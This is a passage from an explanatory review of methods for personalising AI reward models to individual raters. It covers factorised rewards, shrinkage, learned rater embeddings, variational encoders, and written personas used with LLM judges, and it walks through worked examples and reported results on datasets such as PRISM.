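The researchers first embed both responses in a pair and subtract one embedding from the other. A sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rebuild its input from a few active features, then describes the difference. Theirs has 32 features, of which about four are active for a typical pair. A language model reads five pairs on which a feature is strongly active and writes a short description, such as "uses emojis". To check the description, a second model uses it to label 300 other pairs, and the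 researchers keep the feature only if these labels correlate with the feature's actual values.

Across seven datasets, the readable sparse features achieved about two thirds of the improvement over chance that a fine-tuned reward model achieved, but they do seem to reflect what people notice. Some raters in the Community Alignment dataset explained their choices in writing. A language model judged that the explanation matched at least one of the pair's active features in 60% of cases, compared with 33% for four randomly chosen inactive features.

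Movva and colleagues then estimated how much the weight on each feature varied between raters in Community Alignment. The weight on using paragraphs instead of bulleted lists varied most, with a standard deviation of 0.42, compared with 0.22 for the next feature. Paragraphs were unpopular overall, but an estimated 18% of raters preferred them. This fits the PRISM results, where a person's weight on lists and headings hardly changed between conversations.

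To test personalisation, the researchers fitted a shared model to the half of raters who had contributed least, then personalised only the weight on paragraphs for the other half. Each personal estimate started from the population's weight, so a rater with few choices stayed close to the average, an effect called shrinkage. They measured AUC, the chance that the model gives a higher probability of the first response winning to a randomly drawn pair where it won than to one where it lost. With 16 conversations per rater, AUC on held-out conversations rose by up to 1.1%. With only a few conversations to learn from, the gain was larger if the researchers picked those in which the responses differed most on the paragraph feature.

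The improvement is small, but it comes from one number per rater. That number can only affect pairs that differ in format, and most raters already preferred lists, as the population did. PRISM provided less information for fitting personal weights, because each person's 12 weights had to be estimated from about six conversations and the 50-word limit left little room for lists.

Named features also let a developer decide what to personalise. Movva and colleagues chose to personalise format partly because it carries little risk. A model that learned each person's political preferences, by contrast, might show people only views they already hold. With unnamed functions, a developer can't easily personalise format without also personalising politics, because a single function may mix the two.

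### How many functions, and which ones?

With too few functions, the model misses real differences between raters. Adding functions means estimating more weights for each rater, and Barreto and colleagues warn that with too many, the model may in effect become a separate reward model for every training rater. Its functions would then be of little use for describing new raters.

Developers can set the number of functions by testing different values on held-out choices, as Bose and colleagues did with values from 2 to 50. Shenfeld and colleagues gave PReF 40 choices from each new rater and found little improvement beyond six functions. Additional patterns in the table of training choices also stopped explaining much after roughly six, so developers may be able to estimate a sensible number from the table before any training. However, these raters were the language models playing PRISM participants,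 and real people may differ in more ways than the characters a language model can play.

Other results show that the number of functions needed depends heavily on the data. Barreto and colleagues' simulated raters differed on 13 features, and the model needed at least 32 learned functions to stay accurate across different levels of disagreement. In one of the *PAL* experiments on choices between summaries, two prototypes were enough because the labels came from a rule under which one group always preferred the longer summary and the other the shorter. On real choices between AI-generated images, PAL beat earlier models even with a single prototype, and so no personalisation. The researchers suspect that strict instructions had made the raters judge alike.

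Even when the number is right, the choices don't determine which functions the model will learn. Shenfeld and colleagues note that for any invertible matrix R,

wᵀφ = (wᵀR⁻¹)(Rφ)

so a different set of functions with different weights gives exactly the same predictions. In the worked example, we could replace detail and tone with their sum and their difference. The two responses then differ by 0.5 on the sum and 2.5 on the difference. The weights change too:

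| Original weights | New weights (sum, difference) | Difference in reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8, 0.2 | 0.5, 0.3 | 0.25 + 0.75 = 1.0 |
| 0.2, 0.8 | 0.5, −0.3 | 0.25 − 0.75 = −0.5 |

In the original description, both raters like detail and tone but weight them differently. In the new one, they agree completely about one quality and have opposite tastes on another. We can't tell from the raters' choices which description is right, because both predict the same probability for every pair.

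PReF's penalty on large weights discourages some of these alternatives, but it can't rule out rotations of the functions, which leave the total squared weight unchanged. LoRe's restrictions exclude the description above because it contains a negative weight, but they can still allow more than one description. For example, if the two raters in the table are the extremes of the population, LoRe could use each rater's reward as a shared function and give the two raters weights of (1, 0) and (0, 1).

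None of this harms predictions, but it makes individual weights risky to interpret. Shenfeld and colleagues trained PReF on raters simulated to have particular traits, then asked GPT-4 to name the main dimensions PReF had learned. Some of the names, such as "Informal vs. Formal", resembled those traits. Such a label describes the responses at either end of one possible axis, but it doesn't prove that people judge responses along that axis rather than a mixture of several. Movva and colleagues avoid this problem for rater weights by fixing the features first, though the weights still depend on which features the autoencoder found.

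### What the formula assumes

Factorisation assumes that tastes combine linearly, so a rater's liking for jokes adds the same amount to the score whether the response is long or short. However, the shared functions can be as complicated as the network allows. If some people like jokes only in short answers, the model can learn a function that rewards short, funny answers and give it more weight for those people. Each such combination requires another function, and so another weight for each rater.

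Many of the experiments couldn't have shown the formula failing, because their simulated raters followed it by construction. Barreto and colleagues' raters added up their likes and dislikes, and Bose and colleagues created some of theirs by taking weighted averages of ten existing reward models. Barreto and colleagues also ran a harder test in which eight or ten existing reward models each stood in for one rater. They trained on all but one and adapted to the last using 50 choices. Their method matched or beat the pooled model in most cases. However, they had removed every example on which two or fewer of the reward models disagreed with the majority, so the test contained far more disagreement than ordinary data would. A reward model also averages over many people, so its preferences are probably smoother than any one person's.

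The formula also assumes that the same functions can describe every rater. The model can learn a function only if the training raters differ on it and the responses they compare vary in that respect. To the model, a new rater who cares about anything else will look like someone with ordinary tastes and unusually noisy choices. PAL also requires every ideal point to lie between the prototypes, so in the earlier example it would place a person who wants 50-word answers at 100 words, however many choices they made. In Barreto and colleagues' simulations, accuracy for new raters fell when the training raters came from a population with a different mix of tastes, though the pooled model's accuracy fell considerably more.

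Finally, the approach assumes that a rater's weights stay the same from one request to the next. The variation between conversations in PRISM is evidence against this. Factorisation can account for part of that variation because the scoring functions take the prompt as input. If everyone wants more detail in an answer about medicine than in a recipe, the function for detail can give larger scores on medical questions. PAL-B can do the same through its prompt-dependent prototypes. Movva and colleagues' features come from the responses alone, so they can't adjust in this way, although adding the prompt to the embeddings did not improve their predictions.

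Preferences are harder to model when they change with the subject in different ways for different raters. Suppose one rater wants detail about medicine and brevity about cooking, while another wants the opposite. If each rater had a single weight on detail, both weights would come out near zero, as if neither rater cared about detail. Separate functions for medical detail and cooking detail would solve the problem, but the model would then need data on each rater's choices in both subjects.

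## How can a rater's preferences be inferred from a few choices?

Factorisation represents each rater with a few weights, but a developer still has to estimate those weights, often from only a few choices. A new rater might pick the shorter response in each of their first three choices. They may dislike long answers, or they may like them as much as anyone and have happened to see three poor ones. The developer needs a rule for how much three choices should change the model's default predictions.

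### Shrinkage toward the average

The developer has two guesses about the rater's weight on length. The first comes from the rater's own choices and is personal but noisy. The second is the population average, which is precise but ignores the rater. Shrinkage mixes them:

best estimate = ω × own estimate + (1 − ω) × population average

ω = τ² / (τ² + V)

Here τ² is the variance of the true weights between raters, and V is the sampling variance of this rater's own estimate (its standard error squared). ω rises from near zero towards one as raters differ more or as this rater makes more choices.

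The formula minimises the expected squared error, which for any ω is

ω²V + (1 − ω)²τ²

The first part is noise from the rater's own estimate, and the second is the error from treating the rater as average.

In PRISM, Chen and colleagues estimated that the weight on length had a standard deviation of about 0.17 between raters, around an average of 0.23. Suppose the estimate from one rater's choices alone has a standard error of 0.5, roughly what their simulations imply for six conversations. The share given to that rater's own estimate is then ω = 0.0289 / (0.0289 + 0.25), or about 0.10. If the rater's own estimate is −0.5, the best estimate is 0.10 × (−0.5) + 0.90 × 0.23, or about 0.15. The model still predicts that this rater likes longer responses, but slightly less than the average rater does.

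Using only the estimate from the rater's own choices would give an expected squared error of 0.25. Using the average instead would give 0.029, and the best mixture of the two gives 0.026. With this little data, relying on the rater's choices alone therefore gives almost nine times the error of ignoring them, and the best mixture reduces the average's error by only a tenth.

More data improves the estimates, but slowly. The table assumes that the sampling variance is inversely proportional to the amount of data and that the true weights follow a bell curve, in which case about 9% of raters actually prefer shorter responses.

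| Data per rater | Standard error | ω | Raters for whom the model predicts a preference for shorter responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six conversations | 0.5 | 0.10 | Almost none |
| Four times as much | 0.25 | 0.32 | 0.8% |
| Sixteen times as much | 0.125 | 0.65 | 5% |

The developer also has to estimate τ². A common method is to take the variance of the individual estimates across raters and subtract the average sampling variance, which is the variance that noise alone would produce. If the result is negative, the developer sets it to zero and gives every rater the population average. Statisticians call this approach empirical Bayes because it uses the data from all raters to determine how strongly to shrink each rater's estimate.

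### Personal offsets and slopes

Raj applies shrinkage to the way raters use a rating scale. His method, PEBS, starts from a shared reward model that has already been trained and fits a straight line for each rater:

rating(u, i) = α_u r(i) + β_u + noise

Here β_u is the rater's offset and α_u is their slope. PEBS fits a line to each rater's own ratings, then shrinks the slope and offset separately toward their population averages.

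A few ratings are enough to estimate an offset fairly well, because every rating contains information about the offset, whatever the response was like. In PRISM, offsets vary between raters with a standard deviation of about 11 points, and the noise in a single rating has a standard deviation of 23.5 points. With 20 ratings, the sampling variance is 23.5² / 20, or about 28, which gives ω = 0.81.

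Raj tested four versions on held-out ratings by 1,394 PRISM participants.

| Version | Typical error (root mean square, in rating points) |
|---|---|
| Shared score, unadjusted | 27.13 |
| The same line for everyone | 25.52 |
| A separate line for each rater, no shrinkage | 23.73 |
| A separate line for each rater, with shrinkage | 23.33 |

PEBS cut the error by 8.58% compared with using a single line for all raters. Most of the reduction came from personalising the offset, which on its own cut the error by 7.46%. Personalising only the slope cut it by 0.74%.

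Pairwise accuracy was 68.34% with both the shared line and the personal ones, because any line with a positive slope keeps responses in the same order. Suppose the shared model scores two responses 2 and 1. A harsh rater with a slope of 5 and an offset of 40 would give them 50 and 45, and a generous rater with a slope of 12 and an offset of 60 would give them 84 and 72. A negative slope would reverse the order, but only one of the 1,394 raters had one after shrinkage, and it was barely below zero.

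A slope can still change how confident a prediction is. Raj reports that PEBS lowered the average loss on held-out choices by 5.7%, though the loss hardly changed for the median pair. He attributes the improvement to a minority of raters with unusual offsets, but offsets cancel when two scores are compared, so slopes seem a more likely source.

With about three ratings per person, PEBS predicted ratings worse than the single shared line did. With five or more it predicted them better, whereas separate lines without shrinkage needed 20 to match the shared line. In theory, mixing in a little of a rater's own estimate should never make predictions worse on average, but this assumes that the developer knows both variances. PEBS probably did worse at three ratings because the variances had to be estimated from very little data.

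Some of what PEBS learned about a rater was specific to the conversation. When Raj held out whole conversations instead of random ratings, the improvement fell from 8.58% to 5.88%. Shrinkage improved predictions on average but made them worse for 28.1% of raters. Pulling estimates toward the average does the most harm to raters whose tastes really are unusual, and the pull is strongest for raters who have given the fewest ratings. Raj therefore recommends checking how the method treats minority groups.

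### Learned vectors for raters

PEBS can't reorder responses because it only rescales a shared score. *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) instead adds information about the rater to the language model's input. Its framework, P-RLHF, learns a short sequence of vectors, called an embedding, for each rater and places it before the prompt. A language model converts the words of a prompt into vectors before processing them, so the embedding acts like a few extra words. But training sets the embedding's numbers directly, and they don't have to match any real words.

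In one version, a rater's embedding is a common embedding plus a personal offset. The version in *PRISM-X* builds it from a bank of components that all raters share:

e_u = Σ_k w_uk V_k

Each component V_k is a sequence of ten vectors. For Llama 3.1 8B, the model used in *PRISM-X*, ten vectors contain 40,960 numbers, far too many to learn from one person's choices. If the bank had ten components, each rater would need only ten personal weights, one per component.

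The equation resembles factorisation, but its weights mix the network's inputs instead of scores. The reward can depend on this mixture in complicated ways, so doubling a weight does not double any particular part of the reward.

P-RLHF also does without a separate reward model. It builds on direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the assistant on the choices themselves. DPO treats a response's reward as the amount by which training has made the assistant more likely to write it:

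r(y, u) = β log [ π(y | x, u) / π₀(y | x) ]

Here π₀ is the assistant before this training, π is the assistant being trained, and β sets the scale. When rater u chooses y1 over y2, the loss is

−α log σ(r(y1, u) − r(y2, u)) − (1 − α) log σ(r(y1, 0) − r(y2, 0))

The first term uses the rater's own embedding. The second uses a generic embedding, labelled 0, that the model trains on everyone's choices. When raters make opposite choices, these largely cancel in the second term, as in a pooled model, but in the first term they act on each rater's own weights, so the model can still learn opposite tastes. The number α, between 0 and 1, sets the balance between the two terms.

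This loss has no counterpart to V. A rater with three choices gets an embedding in the same way as a rater with 300, and only the shared bank limits how closely that embedding can fit chance patterns in the choices. P-RLHF also can't use a new rater's choices without further training. Until then, the rater gets the generic embedding, although the framework can add a written description of them if one exists. *PRISM-X* tested P-RLHF with returning PRISM participants, whose embeddings the model had already learned.

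### Inferring a hidden taste from past choices

A network that maps a person's choices to a description of their taste can handle new raters without retraining. Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024) introduced this approach in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*. Variational preference learning (VPL) represents a rater's taste as a hidden variable z, a short list of numbers that influences the choices but never appears in the data.

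VPL has two parts, an encoder and a reward model. The encoder takes a few of the rater's past comparisons, each marked to show which response the rater preferred. A language model turns the responses into embeddings, a small network summarises each pair, and an attention layer combines the summaries. The encoder then outputs a mean and a variance for each number in z, the vector that represents the rater's tastes, so it describes a range of plausible tastes instead of a single guess. The reward model, r(x, y, z), scores response y to prompt x using a value of z drawn from that range.

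Training adjusts both parts to maximise

average log-probability of the rater's choices − β × KL(q(z | past choices), p(z))

Here q is the encoder's distribution for this rater, and p is the prior, a standard bell curve that is the same for everyone. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far q has moved from p. (This β is a separate setting from the one in DPO.) For a single number with mean m and variance s², the divergence is

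½ (m² + s² − 1 − ln s²)

The KL divergence between q and the prior is zero when m = 0 and s² = 1, because q is then identical to the prior. For a confident description such as m = 1 and s² = 0.25, it is 0.82. Moving q away from the prior therefore improves the training objective only if it improves the predictions by more than β times the divergence. This resembles shrinkage, because weak evidence should leave the estimate for a rater close to what the model assumes about everyone.

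Poddar and colleagues tested VPL on constructed raters. In one dataset, one type of rater always chose the more helpful of two responses and the other type always chose the more honest one, according to scores from an existing dataset. The researchers kept only the pairs on which the two types disagreed. A pooled model based on GPT-2 predicted the raters' choices correctly 50% of the time, compared with 75% for VPL. With four types, the figures were 53% and 61%.

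These conditions favoured VPL. The types were few and perfectly consistent, and in each test with GPT-2 the encoder drew on a fixed pool of 100 comparisons. Poddar and colleagues compare the pool to a survey from which each new user would answer two to eight questions. Because the questions are fixed, an encoder can learn what particular answers reveal about a user. But PRISM participants wrote their own prompts, so an encoder would have to interpret comparisons it had never seen.

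Like PReF, VPL can choose which questions to ask, picking the comparisons whose answers should be most informative about z. In a simulated robot task, this matched random selection's performance with half as many questions.

Poddar and colleagues also found that the learned rewards could have very different scales for different values of z. This doesn't change any one rater's ranking of responses, but an assistant trained on everyone's rewards at once would mostly learn to please the raters with the largest rewards. One of their remedies replaces each reward with the average probability that the response would beat the alternatives, which always lies between 0 and 1.

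### When the model ignores the hidden variable

Variational models can fail to personalise at all when the encoder gives every rater the same distribution, which researchers call posterior collapse. Kim and Kim (2026) found this in *Swap-Guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* when they trained VPL on a dataset with four constructed types of rater.

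Early in training, z is mostly noise because the encoder hasn't learned to extract useful information from the comparisons. The reward model already has the full prompt and response, so it can predict many of the choices without z, and it learns to give z little weight. Changing z then hardly changes the predictions, so the encoder gets almost no signal about how to improve. The KL penalty becomes the main influence on the encoder, which can minimise the penalty by outputting the prior for every rater, leaving a pooled reward model that doesn't use z.

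A smaller penalty did not prevent the collapse. Kim and Kim tried values of β, the penalty's weight, from 0.0000003 to 0.00003. With four types, VPL collapsed at every value. With two types, it collapsed at the smallest value but not at the middle one.

Kim and Kim diagnose collapse by reversing every choice in a rater's history, which creates a fictitious rater with the opposite tastes. An encoder that uses the choices should produce different outputs for these two raters. In runs that worked, the reversal roughly negated the mean and left the variance unchanged. In collapsed runs, it changed neither.

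Their remedy, swap-guided preference learning (SPL), makes this mirror pattern part of the training objective by adding the loss

½ (1 + cos(m, m_swap)) + η · ½ (1 − cos(l, l_swap))

Here m is the list of means and l is the list of log-variances. The cosine is 1 when two lists point in the same direction and −1 when they point in opposite directions. The loss is zero when reversing the choices flips the sign of each mean and leaves the variances unchanged. If the encoder gives both raters the same nonzero means regardless of their choices, the first part of the loss reaches its maximum of 1.

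SPL has two further components. The first reshapes the bell curve into a more flexible distribution. It shifts the curve using the parts of the encoder's output that flip when the rater's choices are reversed, and stretches it using the parts that stay the same. The second adjusts how strongly z affects the reward, so that a clear signal about a rater has more influence than a vague one.

The table shows results with Llama 3.2 3B at the middle value of β. A hidden number counts as active if its mean varies noticeably between raters.

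| Model | Accuracy, two types | Active numbers in z | Accuracy, four types | Active numbers in z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled | 62.3% | – | 57.1% | – |
| VPL | 62.4% | 88% | 57.0% | 0% |
| SPL | 63.3% | 93% | 61.6% | 82% |

With four types, preventing the collapse raised accuracy by about 4.5 points. With two types, VPL's hidden variable was active but VPL was only 0.1 points more accurate than the pooled model, so a variable can differ between raters without helping to predict their choices. The pooled model scored well above the 50% that Poddar and colleagues reported for two types, which suggests that Kim and Kim kept many pairs on which the types agree, where knowing a rater's type can't help.

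The mirror loss alone does not guarantee personalisation. If everyone prefers correct answers to wrong ones, an encoder could give all the original raters one description and all the reversed raters its opposite. The loss would then be zero, but the model would not have learned to distinguish the original raters from one another. This is unlikely here because the active numbers in the table vary between the original raters. But those raters were again artificial types, with choices based on GPT-4's scores.

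### Weighing each choice by its precision

*Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization*, by Lee, Kweon and colleagues (2026), combines an encoder with factorised rewards. Variational reward factorisation (VRF) learns shared scoring functions, as LoRe and PReF do, but infers a rater's weights from a few choices in one pass through a network. This took 0.6 milliseconds per rater in their tests, compared with 83 to 114 for methods that fit the weights by repeated adjustment. (Both figures leave out the time the language model takes to read the choices.)

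The encoder first turns each of the rater's choices into its own bell curve, with mean m_i and variance s_i². It then combines them, giving more precise curves more weight:

m_u = Σ (m_i / s_i²) / Σ (1 / s_i²), and s_u² = 1 / Σ (1 / s_i²)

Suppose one choice gives a mean of 1 with a variance of 0.25, and another gives a mean of −1 with a variance of 1. Their precisions are 4 and 1, so the combined mean is (4 − 1) / 5 = 0.6 and the variance is 0.2. Shrinkage uses the same precision weighting. If we combine a rater's own estimate, with variance V, and the population average, with variance τ², the weight on the rater's estimate is τ² / (τ² + V).

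The combined variance depends on how many choices there are and how precise each one seems, but not on whether they agree. If two choices each had a variance of 0.25, the combined variance would be 0.125 whether they pointed to 1 and 1 or to 1 and −1. Lee and colleagues want the variance to reflect varied tastes as well as scarce data, and they give an example in which uncertainty is higher for a rater with varied choices than for a more consistent rater with the same number of choices. Under this formula, the difference must come from the variances of the individual choices rather than from disagreement between them.

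VRF next compares the rater's curve with K shared curves called preference bases, each of which belongs to one scoring function. With D numbers in each mean, the distance to base k is

d_k = (1/D) (‖m_u − m_k‖² + ‖s_u − s_k‖²)

The weight on base scoring function k is proportional to exp(−d_k / T), where T controls how sharply the weights favour the nearest base. The weights are positive and sum to one. Because all raters help to train the bases, even a single choice places a new rater among known patterns of taste.

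This matching handles uncertainty differently from shrinkage. If all the bases have the same spread, the second part of the distance is equal for every base and cancels when the weights are calculated, so an uncertain rater gets the same weights as a certain rater with the same mean. If some bases are wider than others, uncertainty moves the rater toward the wider ones, not necessarily toward the population average.

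The last step discounts rewards on which the scoring functions disagree. For a pair of responses, let g_k be the difference between their scores on function k. VRF calculates the weighted mean of these differences, M, and their weighted variance, S², and predicts

P(y1 preferred to y2) = σ( M / √(1 + πS²/8) )

Here π is the ordinary constant 3.14. Suppose two functions give differences of 2 and −1.

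| Weights | M | S² | Chance without the discount | Chance with the discount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.1 | 1.7 | 0.81 | 85% | 81% |
| 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.25 | 62% | 59% |

The discount moves predictions toward 50% but never past it, so it can't change which response the model ranks first. It can affect pairwise accuracy only through training, where it reduces the influence of pairs on which the functions disagree. This effect on training seems to matter, because accuracy on PersonalLLM, a benchmark with simulated raters, fell from 95.3% to 92.6% when Lee and colleagues replaced the discounted loss with the ordinary one. Replacing the precision weighting with a simple average lowered accuracy only to 94.9%.

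VRF's confidence also matched its accuracy more closely than a pooled model's did. On PRISM, its predicted chance of being right differed from its actual accuracy by an average of 2.7 percentage points, compared with 8.4 for the pooled model. Personalisation may not explain the whole difference, because a developer can also make a pooled model less overconfident by dividing all its scores by a constant.

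For unseen PRISM raters, VRF's lead over the next best method was largest, at 1.9 points, when it had only one past choice from each rater. Lee and colleagues take this as evidence that the shared bases help most when data are scarce. But one choice contains very little information about a person, and better scoring functions would also produce a lead. Giving the model another rater's choice instead would distinguish the two explanations, because this should remove only the gain that comes from personal information.

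### Learning across users as they arrive

All of these methods learn about the population from an existing dataset. A new product has no such dataset, so its early users are the only source of information about later ones. *Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users* (Puech, Salakhutdinov and Bertsimas, 2026) studies this case with an AI tutor that can answer in six styles, such as rigorous proofs or worked examples. Each student asks 24 questions, and the system observes which of two answers the student picks for each.

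A language model simulates each student by reading a short profile and choosing between answers on the student's behalf. To check the simulator, two of the researchers judged 204 comparisons for the same profiles. The simulator agreed with one researcher 74% of the time and with the other 73%, while the researchers agreed with each other 70% of the time. So the simulator interprets a profile about as well as a person does, but real students' tastes may be less consistent than those in a written profile.

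The method, CODuel, describes each student with seven numbers: how much the student likes each style, and how much weight to give another model's rating of how well each style suits the question. After every session, it updates a model of how these numbers vary among students. The estimate for the next student starts from that model, and each choice shifts it toward the student's own tastes.

Puech and colleagues measure how far the displayed answers fall short of the best ones available for that student. On a scale where random pairs score 0 and perfect pairs score 100, CODuel scored 44 to 48 across three groups of new students. A version that learned about each student from scratch scored 27 to 30.

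Learning only the students' average tastes was not enough. On one group, two methods that did this both scored 23, below the 30 for learning from scratch. A single bell curve with a learned spread worked as well as CODuel's mixture of several curves, but replacing the mixture with one tight cluster increased the shortfall by 9% to 30%. The spread has the same role as τ² in the shrinkage formula. If it is set too low, the estimate stays close to the average even after a student's choices don't fit it.

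Information from earlier users can also make the system's predictions worse if the next user has little in common with them. CODuel guards against this by predicting each choice twice, once with the population model and once from the current student alone. It uses the population model to pick answers only after at least eight sessions, and only while that model has been the better predictor of past students' choices. In a numerical simulation where users had no shared pattern of tastes, CODuel's shortfall was 13% larger than that of learning from scratch when this safeguard was removed, and about equal to it when the safeguard was kept.

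## Can a written description of the rater replace a history of choices?

The methods in the last section represent each rater as numbers, which the rater can't read and which often work with only one network. A language model can instead use a description of the rater in ordinary words. A developer gives it the description, a prompt and two responses, and asks which response the rater would prefer. Researchers call a language model used this way an LLM (large language model) judge.

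A developer can write the description from a form, for example "a retired man aged 55 to 64". Raters can write their own, as PRISM participants did when they described their values and their ideal assistant. A language model can also infer a description from past choices, such as "prefers direct answers and dislikes lectures". Alternatively, developers can skip the description and paste the past choices into the prompt.

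Forms and self-written descriptions don't require a history of choices, and they may contain facts that a few choices would not reveal. Self-written descriptions can also stay accurate for a long time. In *PRISM-X*, 92% of returning participants agreed that the statement they had written two years earlier still reflected their preferences, although nearly half edited it. But a statement general enough to stay accurate for two years may not help much in predicting a particular choice.

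An inferred description still needs a history of choices. It can't contain more information about the rater than those choices do, but it might put that information in a form that a judge can use more easily.

### How much a value profile keeps

In *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025) measured how much information remains when a language model turns a person's past ratings into a written description. An encoder reads some of the ratings and writes a value profile, which describes the values that might explain them. A decoder then uses the profile to predict the probability of each rating the person could give a new item.

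The researchers trained only the decoder, a 9-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 2, on half the raters and tested it on the other half. They gave the encoder written instructions instead of training it, partly to keep the profiles understandable. If they had trained both models together, the encoder might have learned odd wording that helped the decoder but meant nothing to a person.

To compare different kinds of information about a rater, they trained a separate decoder on each kind, and one more on no rater information at all. The loss for a rating is −log p, where p is the probability the decoder gave to the rating the person actually chose. Then

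usable information = average loss without rater information − average loss with it

Suppose the average loss on new ratings is 0.90 without rater information, 0.70 with the raw examples and 0.75 with a profile. The examples reduce the loss by 0.20 and the profile reduces it by 0.15, so the profile keeps 75% of the usable information in the examples.

Four of the six datasets Sorensen and colleagues used were large enough for firm comparisons. On those four, raw examples of a rater's choices gave the most usable information, and profiles written by Gemini 1.5 Pro kept more than 70% of it. Demographics added little except in a survey of American political opinions, where party and ideology predict many answers. Profiles from smaller encoders helped on only three of the four datasets.

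The 70% figure may not hold for choices between AI responses, because the four large datasets contain opinions, moral judgments and ratings of hate speech or toxicity. In the moral judgments, each "rater" is a written value rather than a person. A profile can also predict ratings well just by describing how severe someone is in general. In the toxicity data, giving each rater one of two shared profiles, either high tolerance for offensive language or sensitivity to potential harm, kept 60% of the usable information. These profiles seem to capture largely general severity, which may not help predict which response a rater will choose. PRISM was the only dataset of choices between AI responses, and with about 8,000 choices its results were too noisy to be conclusive.

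### Inferring a persona and checking it

A rater's choice doesn't show why they made it. Someone who picks a short, secular and well-organised reply may have liked any one of those features. In *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs*, Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues (2025) use a three-step method to try to work out the reason, testing guesses against the rater's other choices.

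1. A language model looks at pairs from the rater's history, guesses which response the rater chose and explains why. The system throws away the explanations that led to wrong guesses. It repeats this on ten random subsets of the history and keeps the set of explanations that best predicts some choices it had held back.
2. The model uses those explanations to write a short description of the rater, called a persona.
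3. With the persona in the prompt, the system repeats the guessing to find the past choices that work best as examples.

The final prompt contains the persona and the selected examples.

The checks are weaker than they sound, because a guess between two responses is right half the time. Raters often had only 5 to 15 choices, so the held-back set was very small. If it contained five choices, and all ten sets of explanations predicted no better than guessing, there would still be an 87% chance that the best set got at least four right.

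Ryan and colleagues tested SynthesizeMe on users of PRISM and of Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare anonymous models. They kept only requests that seemed to leave room for personal taste and response pairs on which five LLM judges strongly disagreed, so a judge with no personal information does little better than chance. The table shows pairwise accuracy with Llama 3.3 70B as the judge. The 95% intervals are about ±4 points for Chatbot Arena and ±1.2 for PRISM.

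| Information about the rater | Chatbot Arena | PRISM |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.7% | 54.4% |
| Demographics | – | 53.9% |
| Notes on past conversations | 57.6% | 54.2% |
| Persona | 53.7% | 53.8% |
| Selected past choices | 62.0% | 57.8% |
| Persona and selected past choices | 62.0% | 57.0% |

The headline gains are 4.4 points on Chatbot Arena and 3.4 on PRISM. The Chatbot Arena gain is relative to using notes on past conversations, and the gain over using no information is 5.3 points. With this judge, all of the improvement came from the past choices. The persona alone did slightly worse than no information, and adding it to the past choices didn't help.

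Personas helped a smaller judge more. Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on Chatbot Arena rose from 53.7% to 59.2% with personas written from instructions refined using the 70B model. Adding past choices raised it to 61.6%. On PRISM, the same personas raised accuracy from 52.8% to 55.0%, and past choices added almost nothing more.

A pooled reward model did better than any of these judges. The 70B version, fine-tuned on choices from the same two datasets, reached 71.5% on Chatbot Arena and 63.5% on PRISM. Adding personas raised these figures by about half a point, well within the margin of error. For a developer with thousands of choices from many people, fitting a good shared model helps much more than describing each person to an untrained judge.

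Text has a practical advantage over a learned vector because a developer can move it from one model to another. Personas and examples that Ryan and colleagues prepared with a small model also helped larger ones, and the method improved accuracy in 12 of 14 tests with judges from other companies.

They also checked whether the personas resembled the people behind them, using GPT-4o-mini to compare each PRISM persona with what the participant had said they wanted from an AI. With personas from the 70B model, it found a strong match for 56% of participants, compared with 46% to 47% when the personas were paired with random participants. Much of what the personas contained, such as a liking for clear and accurate answers, would therefore fit almost anyone.

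### Adding the rater's reasons

SynthesizeMe has to infer why someone made a choice, whereas *PERSONAJUDGE* (He, Qi and colleagues, 2026) asked the raters to explain their choices. The study recruited 32 professional annotators to compare pairs of AI responses. Of these, 21 judged which response was more helpful and 21 judged which was more harmless, with ten doing both. Each annotator made 100 judgments per task and could choose either response or "neutral", which gave 4,200 judgments in total. The annotators then watched a replay of their own session and explained their decisions aloud.

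A language model used up to eight of the annotator's earlier judgments to predict a new one, with or without the explanations and a log of clicks, scrolling and mouse movements. It first predicted whether the annotator had a preference, and then which response they preferred. Guessing at random among the three possible answers would be right 33% of the time. The table shows averages over four models and four different example counts.

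| Information about the annotator | Harmlessness | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.2% | 49.6% |
| Past judgments | 48.9% | 50.1% |
| Past judgments and interface log | 45.7% | 49.2% |
| Past judgments and explanations | 50.5% | 53.7% |
| All three | 46.9% | 51.0% |

Explanations added 1.6 points on harmlessness and 3.6 on helpfulness. The interface log made predictions worse, perhaps because a long list of clicks is hard to connect to a person's reasons. Accuracy levelled off after four examples.

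The largest gain was 9.9 points on harmlessness, where Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached 58.1% with eight explained judgments, compared with 48.2% without personal information. The same setting gained 5.8 points on helpfulness. But this was the best of 64 combinations of model, evidence and number of examples, so it probably benefited from luck. Across all 64, the average gains were 2.8 points on harmlessness and 1.4 on helpfulness.

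He and colleagues tested whether the examples contained information about the individual annotator by replacing them with another annotator's. Accuracy fell by 2.8 points on harmlessness and 4.4 on helpfulness, so the model was using that information.

However, with that information PersonaJudge did only about as well as a very simple rule that always predicts an annotator's most common answer without reading the responses. PersonaJudge was 1.9 points behind the rule on harmlessness and 4.2 points ahead on helpfulness, and neither difference was statistically clear. The comparison slightly disadvantages PersonaJudge, because the researchers balanced the examples between neutral and other answers where they could, which hid how often each annotator chose neutral. But knowing how often someone chooses neutral doesn't reveal which response they prefer. This habit was also the most stable personal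 trait in the study, with a correlation of 0.73 between the two tasks among the ten people who did both.

About a fifth of the judgments differed from the majority of the three people who judged the pair. PersonaJudge predicted 36% to 37% of these correctly. He and colleagues point out that a model that always predicts the majority judgment would get none of them right, but random guessing would get a third.

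Explanations also take time: an annotator needed a little under a minute to judge a pair and about five more minutes to explain the decision. In the time needed for eight explained judgments, the same person could make about 50 without explanations. The extra examples may not help a prompted judge, but they would help a method that estimates personal weights.

### Right about the population and wrong about the person

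Developers often test personalised models with simulated raters, because using real people is slow and expensive. *PRISM-X* compared simulated raters with real ones. Participants talked to four anonymous assistants and ranked them. The researchers then gave GPT-4o each participant's demographics, description of an ideal assistant, statement of values and four transcripts, and asked it to rank the assistants as that participant would.

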